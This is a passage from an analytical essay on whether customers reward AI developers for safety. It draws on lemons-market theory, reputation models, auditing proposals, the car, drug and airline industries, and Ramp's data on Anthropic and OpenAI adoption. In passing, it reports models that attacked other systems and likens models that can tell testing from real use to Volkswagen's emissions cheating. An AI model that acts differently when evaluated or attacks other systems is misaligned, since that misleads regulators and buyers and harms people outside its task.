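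Tsoy argues that rivalry between developers would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged. A competing offer improves a customer's bargaining position, but it doesn't change how much an extra unit of safety saves that customer. This extension assumes that switching developers is difficult and that developers are alike. Because of the second assumption, it cannot show whether a cautious developer would take customers from a careless one. The two-business example gives an upper limit on the safety premium, since a business with sole access to the safer AI model would pay at most 0.0135 for it, or 23% of its original profit.

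Tsoy's model covers only part of frontier AI safety. It excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow. Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the business money, and shifting the same liability from the business to the developer changes the fee but not the level of safety.

In Tsoy's model, safety work also never makes the product less useful. But restrictions meant to prevent bioweapons got in the way of work at the scientific company that spoke on *All-In*. Tsoy's result is therefore a good argument that the market will pay for customer-facing safety, but it gives little reason to think the market will pay for external safety.

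Surveys of buyers don't show how large the premium is. In Futurum Group's survey, buyers' top goals were productivity and lower costs. Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies, so it is not a disinterested source. Buyers with those goals could also still pay a great deal for reliability, because an AI model that makes fewer errors raises productivity and lowers costs. Measuring the premium would require asking buyers how much more they would pay for, say, half as many errors.

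### When buyers cannot tell

The businesses in Tsoy's model know how safe the AI model is when they agree on a fee, but real buyers know much less. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. A lower price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market as the price falls. At a price of 0.6, the average car for sale is worth 0.45 to a buyer. In this example, nobody buys a car at any price.

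AI developers face a milder version of the problem. Suppose careful safety work costs a developer 10 per customer and saves the customer 15, but customers cannot tell which developers have done it. If half the developers do this work, customers will pay 7.5 extra for any AI model. The careful developers then lose 2.5 per customer, while the careless ones gain 7.5. As careful developers give up the work, the extra payment shrinks towards zero. This happens because, in Akerlof's words, "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group". Caution can therefore disappear even if every customer would have paid for it.

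A buyer can test an AI model before signing a contract, but testing works much better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose one model fails badly once in 100,000 uses and another fails ten times as often. If a buyer tries each 1,000 times, the safer one has a 99% chance of showing no serious failure, and the worse one has a 90% chance. The buyer would most likely conclude they were equally safe. A large company would see the difference after a year of ordinary use, but a small one might not.

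Quick and honest feedback may not teach buyers much either. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people each make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to decide for them. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were "lemons", which were right 15% of the time. The rest were right 90% of the time.

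After every decision, participants saw whether the answer was right, but those who had no other information adapted very little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

Other groups saw an accuracy label that exposed two thirds of the lemons and left the rest looking like good systems. With three lemons, participants who saw the label got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten. With six they got about 0.8 more, and with nine the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Another group faced nine lemons but had full information, so they could always identify the good system. They used the AI systems for only 58% of their decisions, although the good one was very likely more accurate than they were.

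The experiment tested only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument, since it had no sellers who could change their prices or leave the market. The set of AI systems also changed after every decision, so none could earn a reputation.

### What a reputation can enforce

Frontier developers are few and well known, and they sell to the same customers month after month. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies for hidden quality because a disappointed buyer can retaliate by not buying again. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when that threat is strong enough to make sellers deliver the quality they promised.

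In their model, a firm that secretly lowers its quality fools its customers for one period. Then every customer finds out, and the firm can never again sell anything whose quality buyers can't check in advance. It stays honest only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain.

The threat of losing customers can keep a firm from cheating only if the firm charges more than its costs. If competition pushed the price of the better product down to what it cost to make, the firm would lose nothing when its customers left, so it would always cheat. A safety premium therefore repays a developer for its caution and also gives it profits to lose if it becomes careless.

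The condition is easy to write down. Let π be the yearly profit that depends on the developer's reputation, *g* the yearly saving from quietly skipping some safety work, and *r* the yearly discount rate. If customers always find out after a year, honesty pays when π is at least *r*·*g*. The same reasoning extends to shortcuts that customers may not notice. If they have only a probability *d* of finding out each year, honesty pays when

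π ≥ *r*·*g*/*d*

Suppose a developer could save $100 million a year by being less cautious than it claims, and discounts the future at 10%. If customers are sure to notice within a year, a reputation worth $10 million a year is enough to keep the developer honest. If the chance of noticing is 5%, the reputation must be worth $200 million a year, and if the chance is 0.1%, it must be worth $10 billion a year.

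Concern for their reputation should give developers a strong incentive to prevent leaks and wrong answers, which customers notice quickly. They have much less reason to maintain safeguards against rare disasters, because a developer could neglect those safeguards for years before anyone outside the company knew.

Klein and Leffler also point out that reputation fails if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale. The firm has no reason to be honest in that final period, so buyers won't pay extra for quality. That leaves the firm with no premium to protect in the period before, so it would cheat then as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can still work if nobody knows the end date.

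Frontier developers don't plan to shut down, but some may believe that the first company to build a powerful enough system will take most of the market. A developer that thought it was close to building such a system would have less reason to worry about disappointing its current customers.

Klein and Leffler also explain why honest firms buy expensive signs and advertising that tell buyers almost nothing about the product. This spending loses its value if the firm's reputation collapses, so buyers can treat it as a kind of deposit. An AI developer's spending to promote its safety record might work the same way. It would show that the developer has a reputation to lose, but buyers would still have to guess whether the potential loss was enough to keep the developer careful.

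### Why the usual incentives are weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers, liability law and regulation give AI companies reasons to act responsibly, as they do in other industries, but that each of these incentives appeared to be weaker for AI companies.

They said the problem for customers was a lack of information. Customers cannot judge the safety of complex AI systems directly, just as they cannot inspect the software in an aircraft. They could wait to see which systems fail, but this would expose them and the public to failures, some of which might be irreversible.

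Askell and colleagues added that the companies themselves may not know how safe their systems are. This differs from Akerlof's problem, in which only the seller knows the product's quality. A developer that honestly overestimates its system's safety will invest too little in safety, and its reputation for honesty may make customers slower to notice. Anthropic has since had trouble interpreting ambiguous test results, which supports the point.

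They also argued that market feedback could come too late if progress was sudden. A developer whose new system put it years ahead of its rivals could profit from that lead even if customers later judged the system unsafe.

Askell and colleagues described this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that later entrants often do better. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they thought this was unrealistic because employees and investors may want to avoid harming people. Their argument is therefore about how much safety commercial incentives alone would produce.

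### Certification as a partial remedy

Buyers who cannot judge an AI model themselves could rely on someone who can. In theory, even voluntary disclosure should reveal most developers' quality. If developers could prove their quality cheaply, the best one would do so. Buyers would then think less of those that stayed silent, which would give the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stayed silent.

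Erlei and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that voluntary disclosure often fails in practice, because sellers publish flattering results and withhold the rest. Compulsory disclosure and outside verification have worked better. Restaurants became cleaner when diners could easily see their hygiene grades. Public report cards in healthcare had a mixed effect, because they also led providers to avoid riskier patients. A developer could similarly improve its safety score by training its model for the test.

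Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply Akerlof's reasoning to frontier developers. They argue that responsible developers spend more on safety, while "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense". They want outside experts with access to confidential information to check those claims. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

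Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, and the fourth would let an auditor rule out any serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

Outside evaluation was still limited in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated organizations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw an AI model's training data or internal workings, and they usually had at most a few weeks to test it. Developers took part voluntarily and negotiated the terms, so an evaluator that published harsh findings risked losing access to the next model.

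Certification is more mature for the kinds of safety that buyers need for themselves. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, who check how well a company protects its systems and data. Audits of dangers specific to AI are far less developed, partly because conventional security auditing began much earlier, so the difference doesn't prove that buyers care only about their own losses.

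An auditor also needs a reason to be strict. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor may approve bad work to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers could pay instead, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence about which works best.

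Audits also cost money, so the only developer to accept them will be at a disadvantage unless customers reward it. Brundage and colleagues expect governments and regulated industries to do this through their choice of suppliers. That is plausible for customer-facing safety, where buyers mainly lack information, but information is not enough for external safety. A bank could learn from an audit which AI model was hardest to misuse for making a weapon, and still buy a different one because it answered customers' questions better.

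## Caution and customers in cars, aviation and medicines

Car makers, airlines and drug companies have sold dangerous products for much longer than AI developers. Their records give some evidence of whether customers reward careful companies and whether commercial pressure makes companies less careful.

### Selling safety to car buyers

In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with an advertising campaign about surviving crashes. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US road safety agency, reports that every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact in a crash, and that buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget of nearly $22 million to promote safety, while its main rival, the Chevrolet division of General Motors (GM), advertised horsepower and racing wins.

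Chevrolet pulled ahead that winter, and by March Ford was introducing new advertisements about style and performance. Many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Curbside Classic's article for car enthusiasts, *1956 Ford Customline*, quotes the company's head, Henry Ford II, on the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The Henry Ford museum's page about one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, repeats the verdict.

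Ronan disagrees with that verdict. Car sales fell across the industry in 1956, but Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. By Ford's count, one buyer in seven ordered seat belts and 45% ordered the padding, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. GM, which had opposed seat belts, began offering them as an option within months.

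These figures are good evidence that safety didn't drive buyers away, but weaker evidence that it attracted many, because nobody knows how Ford would have done without the campaign. Ford's share also rose faster the next year, to 30.4%, when the company kept the safety equipment but advertised style and performance. In a survey, 14% of people who bought a Ford in 1956 said safety was their main reason for choosing it, which is enough customers to be valuable to a car maker but too few to sustain one.

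Buyers also had trouble telling good seat belts from bad ones. Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, tested 39 brands in 1956, and two thirds failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts sold as options on new Chevrolets. No federal law set a minimum for car safety until 1966.

Volvo had more lasting success in selling safety. The company introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, let other car makers use the design, and built its brand around safety for decades. It sells only about 1% of the world's new cars, and it has changed owners twice since 1999. A reputation for safety can evidently help a small car maker survive, although Volvo's customers also pay for comfort and style. An AI developer with such a small market share would struggle to stay at the frontier.

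Crash-test ratings help buyers see differences in safety they could not judge for themselves. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a test in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested, one of them a Volvo, scored "good" or "acceptable". Other manufacturers had built cars that did well in the older tests, and many redesigned them once the new results were public.

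Ratings therefore gave car makers a commercial reason to improve, but mainly in what the tests measured. For decades the US government's star ratings covered only the people inside the car. A heavier car tends to protect its occupants better and do more harm to the people it hits, so buyers could pay for their own safety and make the road more dangerous for others.

### What a safety failure costs

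Another measure of the reward for caution is how much companies lose when a product turns out to be dangerous. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied 32 recalls of drugs and medical products between 1974 and 1982. They compared each company's share price with the rest of the market in the two weeks around the news. The average company lost 6.1% of its market value, while the direct costs of the recall, such as destroying faulty stock, came to about 0.5%.

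Jarrell and Peltzman thought much of the gap was lost goodwill, because investors expected customers to buy less of the company's other products too. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory that a brand gives a company something to lose if it sells bad products.

Competing drug makers also lost value, about 1.2% in the same two weeks. If customers had simply moved from the careless company to more careful ones, those competitors should have gained value. Recalls seem to have made investors more pessimistic about the whole industry, so careful companies lost value because of other companies' failures.

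Shareholders lost less from car recalls, an average of 1.6% across 116 large recalls by GM, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. Jarrell and Peltzman could not show that recalling more cars led to a larger loss. Each company had two or three large recalls a year, so investors may have already allowed for them in the share price.

Car makers seem to learn from recalls. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that increases in recall size led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because cars became more reliable. This adaptation towards caution resembles the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made after their models attacked other systems.

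Share prices are a poor measure of harm that takes years to appear. Jarrell and Peltzman suggested that shareholders might lose more from a recall than the public did. One of their examples was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to the deaths of some users. Its maker, A. H. Robins, lost about $150 million in market value in 1974, and Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that the recall and lawsuits would cost less than a third of that. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and a judge later put the amount needed for injured women at almost $2.5 billion. The company lost its place in the market more because of the courts than because of its customers.

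### Tylenol's recovery

The best-known example of caution benefiting a company is Johnson & Johnson's response to the Tylenol poisonings. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller and killed seven people in the Chicago area. Tylenol had earned the company 15% to 20% of its profits the year before, according to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982). Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) recounts that a prominent advertising executive predicted the name would disappear within a year.

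Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles of Tylenol, which cost the company $50 million after tax. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials feared that the recall would increase the panic, and the FBI argued that it would encourage terrorists. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reports that the brand's market share fell from 35% to 7% and was back to nearly 29% a year later.

The recovery doesn't show that customers preferred a careful company to a careless one. Johnson & Johnson was not to blame for the poisonings, and it recalled the capsules after the deaths, when many customers would have avoided them anyway. To win customers back, it gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, with a total face value four times the after-tax cost of the recall.

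Regulation also protected Johnson & Johnson from cheaper competitors. The company put Tylenol capsules back on sale in triple-sealed packages, which cost more than ordinary ones. The FDA soon required tamper-resistant packaging for all such medicines, so rivals could not save money by leaving out the seals. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, two other brands ran advertising campaigns about safety and reported gaining some ground on Tylenol.

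Jarrell and Peltzman found that Johnson & Johnson still lost almost 16% of its market value in the two weeks around the first reports of the Tylenol poisonings, about 12 times their estimate of the direct costs. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found losses far beyond the direct costs. Of the later painkiller poisonings, only the 1986 Tylenol case led to significant stock-market losses. Tylenol was the leading brand both times, and the other brands had much less reputation to lose.

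The Tylenol case may also be unusual in how well a fast response worked. In recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007, share prices fell further when companies acted early than when they waited. Investors may have taken an early recall as a sign that the problem was serious. If so, a careful company can lose market value by being the first to admit a danger.

### Air crashes

An airline crash is front-page news, and passengers can easily choose another carrier. Insurance covers most of the airline's direct costs, so any strong commercial penalty has to come from lost customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand for an airline's flights after a crash with the demand otherwise expected. They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, and weak signs of one afterwards.

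Airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount after crashes, but the average loss was only about $4.5 million, or $45,000 per death if a crash killed 100 people. Borenstein and Zimmerman called the losses quite small compared with the total cost to society. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents but concluded that these gave airlines no direct motive to become safer.

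The economist Ian Savage argues that, in theory, airlines should offer different levels of safety, as they do with comfort. In practice, he says, they rarely compete openly on safety. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, and serious accidents are too rare for them to compare major carriers. An airline that advertised its safety might also remind people of the risk of a crash.

### Profits and accidents

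If customers don't punish airlines much, financial pressure could tempt them to spend less on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose related the number of accidents involving death, serious injury or substantial aircraft damage to each airline's operating margin in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin made it less likely that financial losses caused by an accident would be mistaken for its cause. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign operations, the difficult conditions in Alaska, and changes in technology.

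When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate had only borderline statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link is therefore probably not explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both safety and profits.

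The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in profits went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest. The accident data were too sparse to establish a difference between the groups, but the groups did differ in less serious incidents. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. For large ones, higher profits went with more reports, which might reflect better reporting rather than worse safety.

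Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut back on safety in a bad year. If so, regulation can substitute for financial slack, because a company must keep taking the required precautions even when it is short of money.

A later study by Peter Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern. BYU, Madsen's university, reports that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target. For every 10% that results differed from the target, an accident was 7% less likely. One plausible explanation is that an airline just short of its target can reach it with a few small savings, while one far below it has little to gain from them.

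Both studies suggest that financial goals can affect safety, but they disagree about when the danger is greatest. Rose's evidence suggests that an AI developer would be most tempted to cut corners when it is losing money, while Madsen's suggests that it might be at least as tempted when it is about to meet a sales forecast or catch a rival. Madsen's evidence is closer to Dafoe's account of AI competition, in which pressure is greatest when the contest is close.

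### Whether cutting corners wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building a superintelligence with today's methods would cause a catastrophe, doubt that careless AI companies will fail before they become dangerous. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "corner-cutting is often competitive" and give Volkswagen and Boeing as examples.

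Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Software in its diesel cars turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test, then reduced them on the road. Most of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust. The buyers got a car that seemed clean and drove well, so they had little reason to complain until the scandal reduced its resale value. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on real roads, and regulators forced the company to admit the cheating.

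Volkswagen's emissions cheating eventually cost it more than $30 billion. Yet in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, it sold more vehicles than any other manufacturer. Emissions rules already existed and customers could buy from competitors, but neither was enough to make Volkswagen lose its market position.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Yudkowsky and Soares blame flaws in a flight control system that managers knew about and downplayed. Boeing had developed the plane in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus model. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down how much the plane differed from older 737s.

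Yudkowsky and Soares note that both companies are still giants. They say it isn't obvious that a culture of cutting corners has made either company less competitive, even after the settlements and the damage to their brands.

Boeing fits that description less well than Volkswagen does. Its commercial aircraft deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863, and Boeing stayed behind Airbus for years. But regulators caused most of the immediate drop by grounding the MAX, which stopped deliveries. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill.

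The survival of Volkswagen and Boeing also doesn't show how often cutting corners succeeds, because a list of companies that are still large leaves out those that failed, such as Robins and Takata. Takata went bankrupt in 2017 after its airbags exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers. Volkswagen and Boeing were already enormous when they cut corners, and their size helped them pay the penalties. Either might have done better by being honest. In Rose's data, less safe airlines tended to be less profitable, at least among smaller airlines, although the weak profits seem to have come first.

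The evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower reply, that a reckless company can be competent and stay in business for a long time, but it doesn't show that recklessness is usually an advantage. Volkswagen cheated for about seven years before it was caught, and the Dalkon Shield bankrupted Robins 11 years after the company stopped selling it. Such late penalties can deter other companies, but they don't prevent the first harm.

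### What carries over to AI

The cases differ in ways that matter for applying them to AI.

| Case | Who was harmed | Could buyers see the difference? | Did rules set a minimum? | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's 1956 safety campaign | Drivers and passengers | They could see the equipment but not judge its quality | No federal rules | Gained a little market share, then dropped the campaign |
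| Tylenol, 1982 | Customers | Yes, once the new seals appeared | Yes, but not for tamper-resistant packaging until after the deaths | Recovered most of its market share |
| Dalkon Shield | Customers | Not when they chose it | Few rules for medical devices at the time | Went bankrupt |
| US airline crashes | Mostly passengers and crew | Rarely | Yes | Usually lost little |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | Not before the crashes | Yes | Fell behind Airbus but remained one of two main suppliers |
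| Volkswagen diesels | Mostly people outside the car | No | Yes, but the company evaded them | Remained one of the largest car makers |

Most of the victims were customers, or customers of the companies that bought the product, so these cases are a fair guide to customer-facing safety in AI. A business that buys an unreliable model is much like someone who buys an unreliable car, and published ratings could help both. The Volkswagen case is the closest match for external safety, and there customers did not notice the problem or stop it. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the theory that buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

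AI models that can tell a test from real use closely resemble Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, but an AI developer might not know that its model behaves differently under testing. In both cases, a good test score can mislead regulators and buyers about how the product behaves in normal use.

Airline accidents were also frequent enough to study. Rose's data contain nearly 1,000 across all airlines and years, yet the effect of profits on accidents among large airlines remained unclear. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Developers can learn from frequent small failures, as car makers learn from recalls, but customers cannot compare developers' records on a disaster that has never happened.

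Most of these industries were regulated, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety came from customers alone. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the threat of lawsuits over dangerous products may add little where market forces and safety rules already give companies reasons to be careful, and studies of several widely sold products support this. Similarly, customers may appear to have little influence on airline safety partly because the rules already keep every major airline fairly safe.

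Frontier AI developers have far fewer binding safety rules than airlines do, so they can differ more in how safe they are, which gives customers more scope to reward a safer developer. They also have more freedom to cut precautions when money is short. If Rose is right about why financial pressure affected safety most at small airlines, it should affect AI safety more than it affected safety at the largest carriers.

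## Whether safety won Anthropic its business customers

Anthropic looks like the best evidence that customers will reward a cautious developer, though businesses may have chosen it because its models were good at writing software. In the spring of 2026, it overtook OpenAI in the number of American businesses paying for its products, according to Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for other firms. At the time, Anthropic charged more than OpenAI and was in a dispute with the US government over how its models could be used. If businesses chose Anthropic because they thought it was safer, it earned a safety premium that may have covered the whole cost of its precautions.

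### What Ramp counts

Ramp (2026) counts a business as a customer of an AI developer if it paid that developer anything during the month. The sample now covers more than 85,000 US businesses. A dental practice with one subscription counts as much as a software company that spends millions. A business that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI counts toward both companies' percentages, so the two can rise together, unlike the market shares in the share equation, which always add up to 100%.

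In April, 34.4% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic's figure had been under 8% a year earlier. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put Anthropic at 41.0% and OpenAI at 39.5%. Ramp reported a rise of 2.5 points for Anthropic that month. The two published figures differ by more, 6.6 points, because Ramp had changed its method in between.

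Subtracting the reported changes from the May figures gives revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore still ahead in April by the new method, and Anthropic overtook it in May. The revision added about four points to Anthropic's April figure and seven to OpenAI's, so the old method probably missed more of OpenAI's customers than of Anthropic's.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | Change in points | OpenAI | Events |
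|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | | | | |
| January | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | Anthropic's coding product becomes widely popular |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% | Anthropic drops its promise to pause; Trump orders agencies to stop using its products |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% | The Pentagon's designation takes effect |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | |
| **New method** | | | | |
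| April (implied) | 38.5% | | 39.6% | |
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | A government order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | |
| September | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% | |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | |

The August row gives the figures as first published in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp later lowered both by 0.3 points, so September's 43.8% counts as a small rise even though it matches the August figure shown here. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026). SpaceX's AI business grew fastest that month, rising 2.2 points to 6.3%.

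Ramp describes its customers as larger, faster-growing and more open to new technology than the average American business, although software startups make up less than 10% of them. In September, 55.9% of them paid for some kind of AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that only 19.8% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's representative survey were using AI in the spring, but the survey asked about use in the previous two weeks, not payment. Ramp's data also leave out the use of free tools such as Google's Gemini (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

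An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's large corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*). This is only partly right, because Ramp also counts invoices, which make up most of the payments it handles. But its data leave out companies that manage their spending through another provider, as many large corporations do.

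The number of paying businesses is also a poor guide to revenue. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the businesses in the data. The median firm that pays for AI spends about $16 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spends about $10,200. A developer could therefore lead Ramp's count even if it earned much less than its rival.

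Anthropic seems to lead in spending too. Developers charge many business customers by the token, a small unit of text. Among businesses that use Ramp's tool for tracking these charges, Anthropic received 60.5% of the spending in the week ending 23 October and OpenAI 35.1%. Four weeks earlier the figures were 51.3% and 44.2%. Ramp warns that this smaller sample does not represent all the AI spending it handles. Each company's share also moved about nine points in four weeks, so a single week's figures are probably weak evidence.

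### Coding, quality and price

Anthropic was growing quickly before either of its clashes with the government. Kharazian's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose 2.1 points to 14.3% in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) attributes part of the January growth to the new coding product.

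Spending patterns support that explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* shows that OpenAI still led overall in March, but Anthropic was already ahead in information, which includes software, by 63% to 54%, in finance by 52% to 46%, and in professional services by 47% to 44%. It also led among venture-backed firms, by 66% to 59%.

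In March, OpenAI led in health care, where a wrong answer can injure someone and a leak can expose medical records. Anthropic should have done well there if safety had been its main attraction. Its lead in finance could be explained by either safety or coding, since banks care about reliability and also employ many programmers.

Model quality matters, but it does not explain Anthropic's customer growth in every month. In the spring, Ramp reported frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results, yet Anthropic kept gaining customers. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, though, that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic by August. Kharazian thought this might be because developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while price and strict data-storage rules had held back Anthropic's top model. Kitson adds that companies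 regularly change suppliers when a new model comes out.

Low prices did not win Anthropic its customers. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, but says Codex was cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Anthropic still had more demand than its computers could serve. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts while OpenAI was more flexible.

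Customers might pay more for Anthropic's product than for a similar one because they value safety, or because programmers find Claude Code better in daily work than the benchmarks suggest. A company that pays its engineers $100 an hour could easily save enough to justify the higher price if a coding agent gets slightly more jobs right without supervision.

Ramp's explanation begins with the engineers and enthusiasts who adopted AI first, liked Claude early on, and brought it to their colleagues. By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. This account fits Anthropic's early focus on business customers and explains how a product for programmers could spread to firms that write little software. Some of those first users may have preferred Anthropic because of its concern with safety, but payment records cannot show that.

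Many of Anthropic's customers did not leave OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January about 79% of them also paid OpenAI, and that each company lost about 4% of its business customers a month. Most of Anthropic's new customers were adding it as a second supplier. A few months later, 52% of firms using either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). If that figure applies to the April percentages published at the time, about two thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI.

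This makes it less likely that safety decided most purchases, because a business that thought OpenAI was dangerously careless would probably not keep paying it for other work. However, Ramp also reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

### Trust, image and stated reasons

Kharazian doubts that product quality alone won Anthropic its business customers and suggests that the company had become "cool". He compares the choice between Claude and ChatGPT to the blue and green message bubbles that show who owns an iPhone. His examples are the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who said they had started using Claude after a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

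If Kharazian is right, some customers may have rewarded Anthropic for external safety. Its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance mainly protects people who aren't its customers. The theory of market failure predicts that buyers won't pay for such protection, but people sometimes pay to be associated with a cause, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do. But a singer's choice of chatbot is weak evidence about corporate purchasing, and Kharazian offers the idea as a possibility.

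No public survey seems to cover why business customers chose Anthropic. The emphasis on productivity and cost in Futurum Group's survey fits the coding explanation better than the cultural one.

### Thompson's argument about belief

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's concern with safety helps it in a different way. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) starts with the company's announcement in April of Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for public release. Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Cynics suspect marketing, because it is puzzling that Anthropic would sell the model at all if it was so dangerous.

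Thompson finds ordinary business reasons why AI developers have to keep selling their best models and try to stop others from copying them. Developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and competitors then train cheaper models on the outputs and give them away. He expects most of the profit in the long run to go to whoever deals directly with users.

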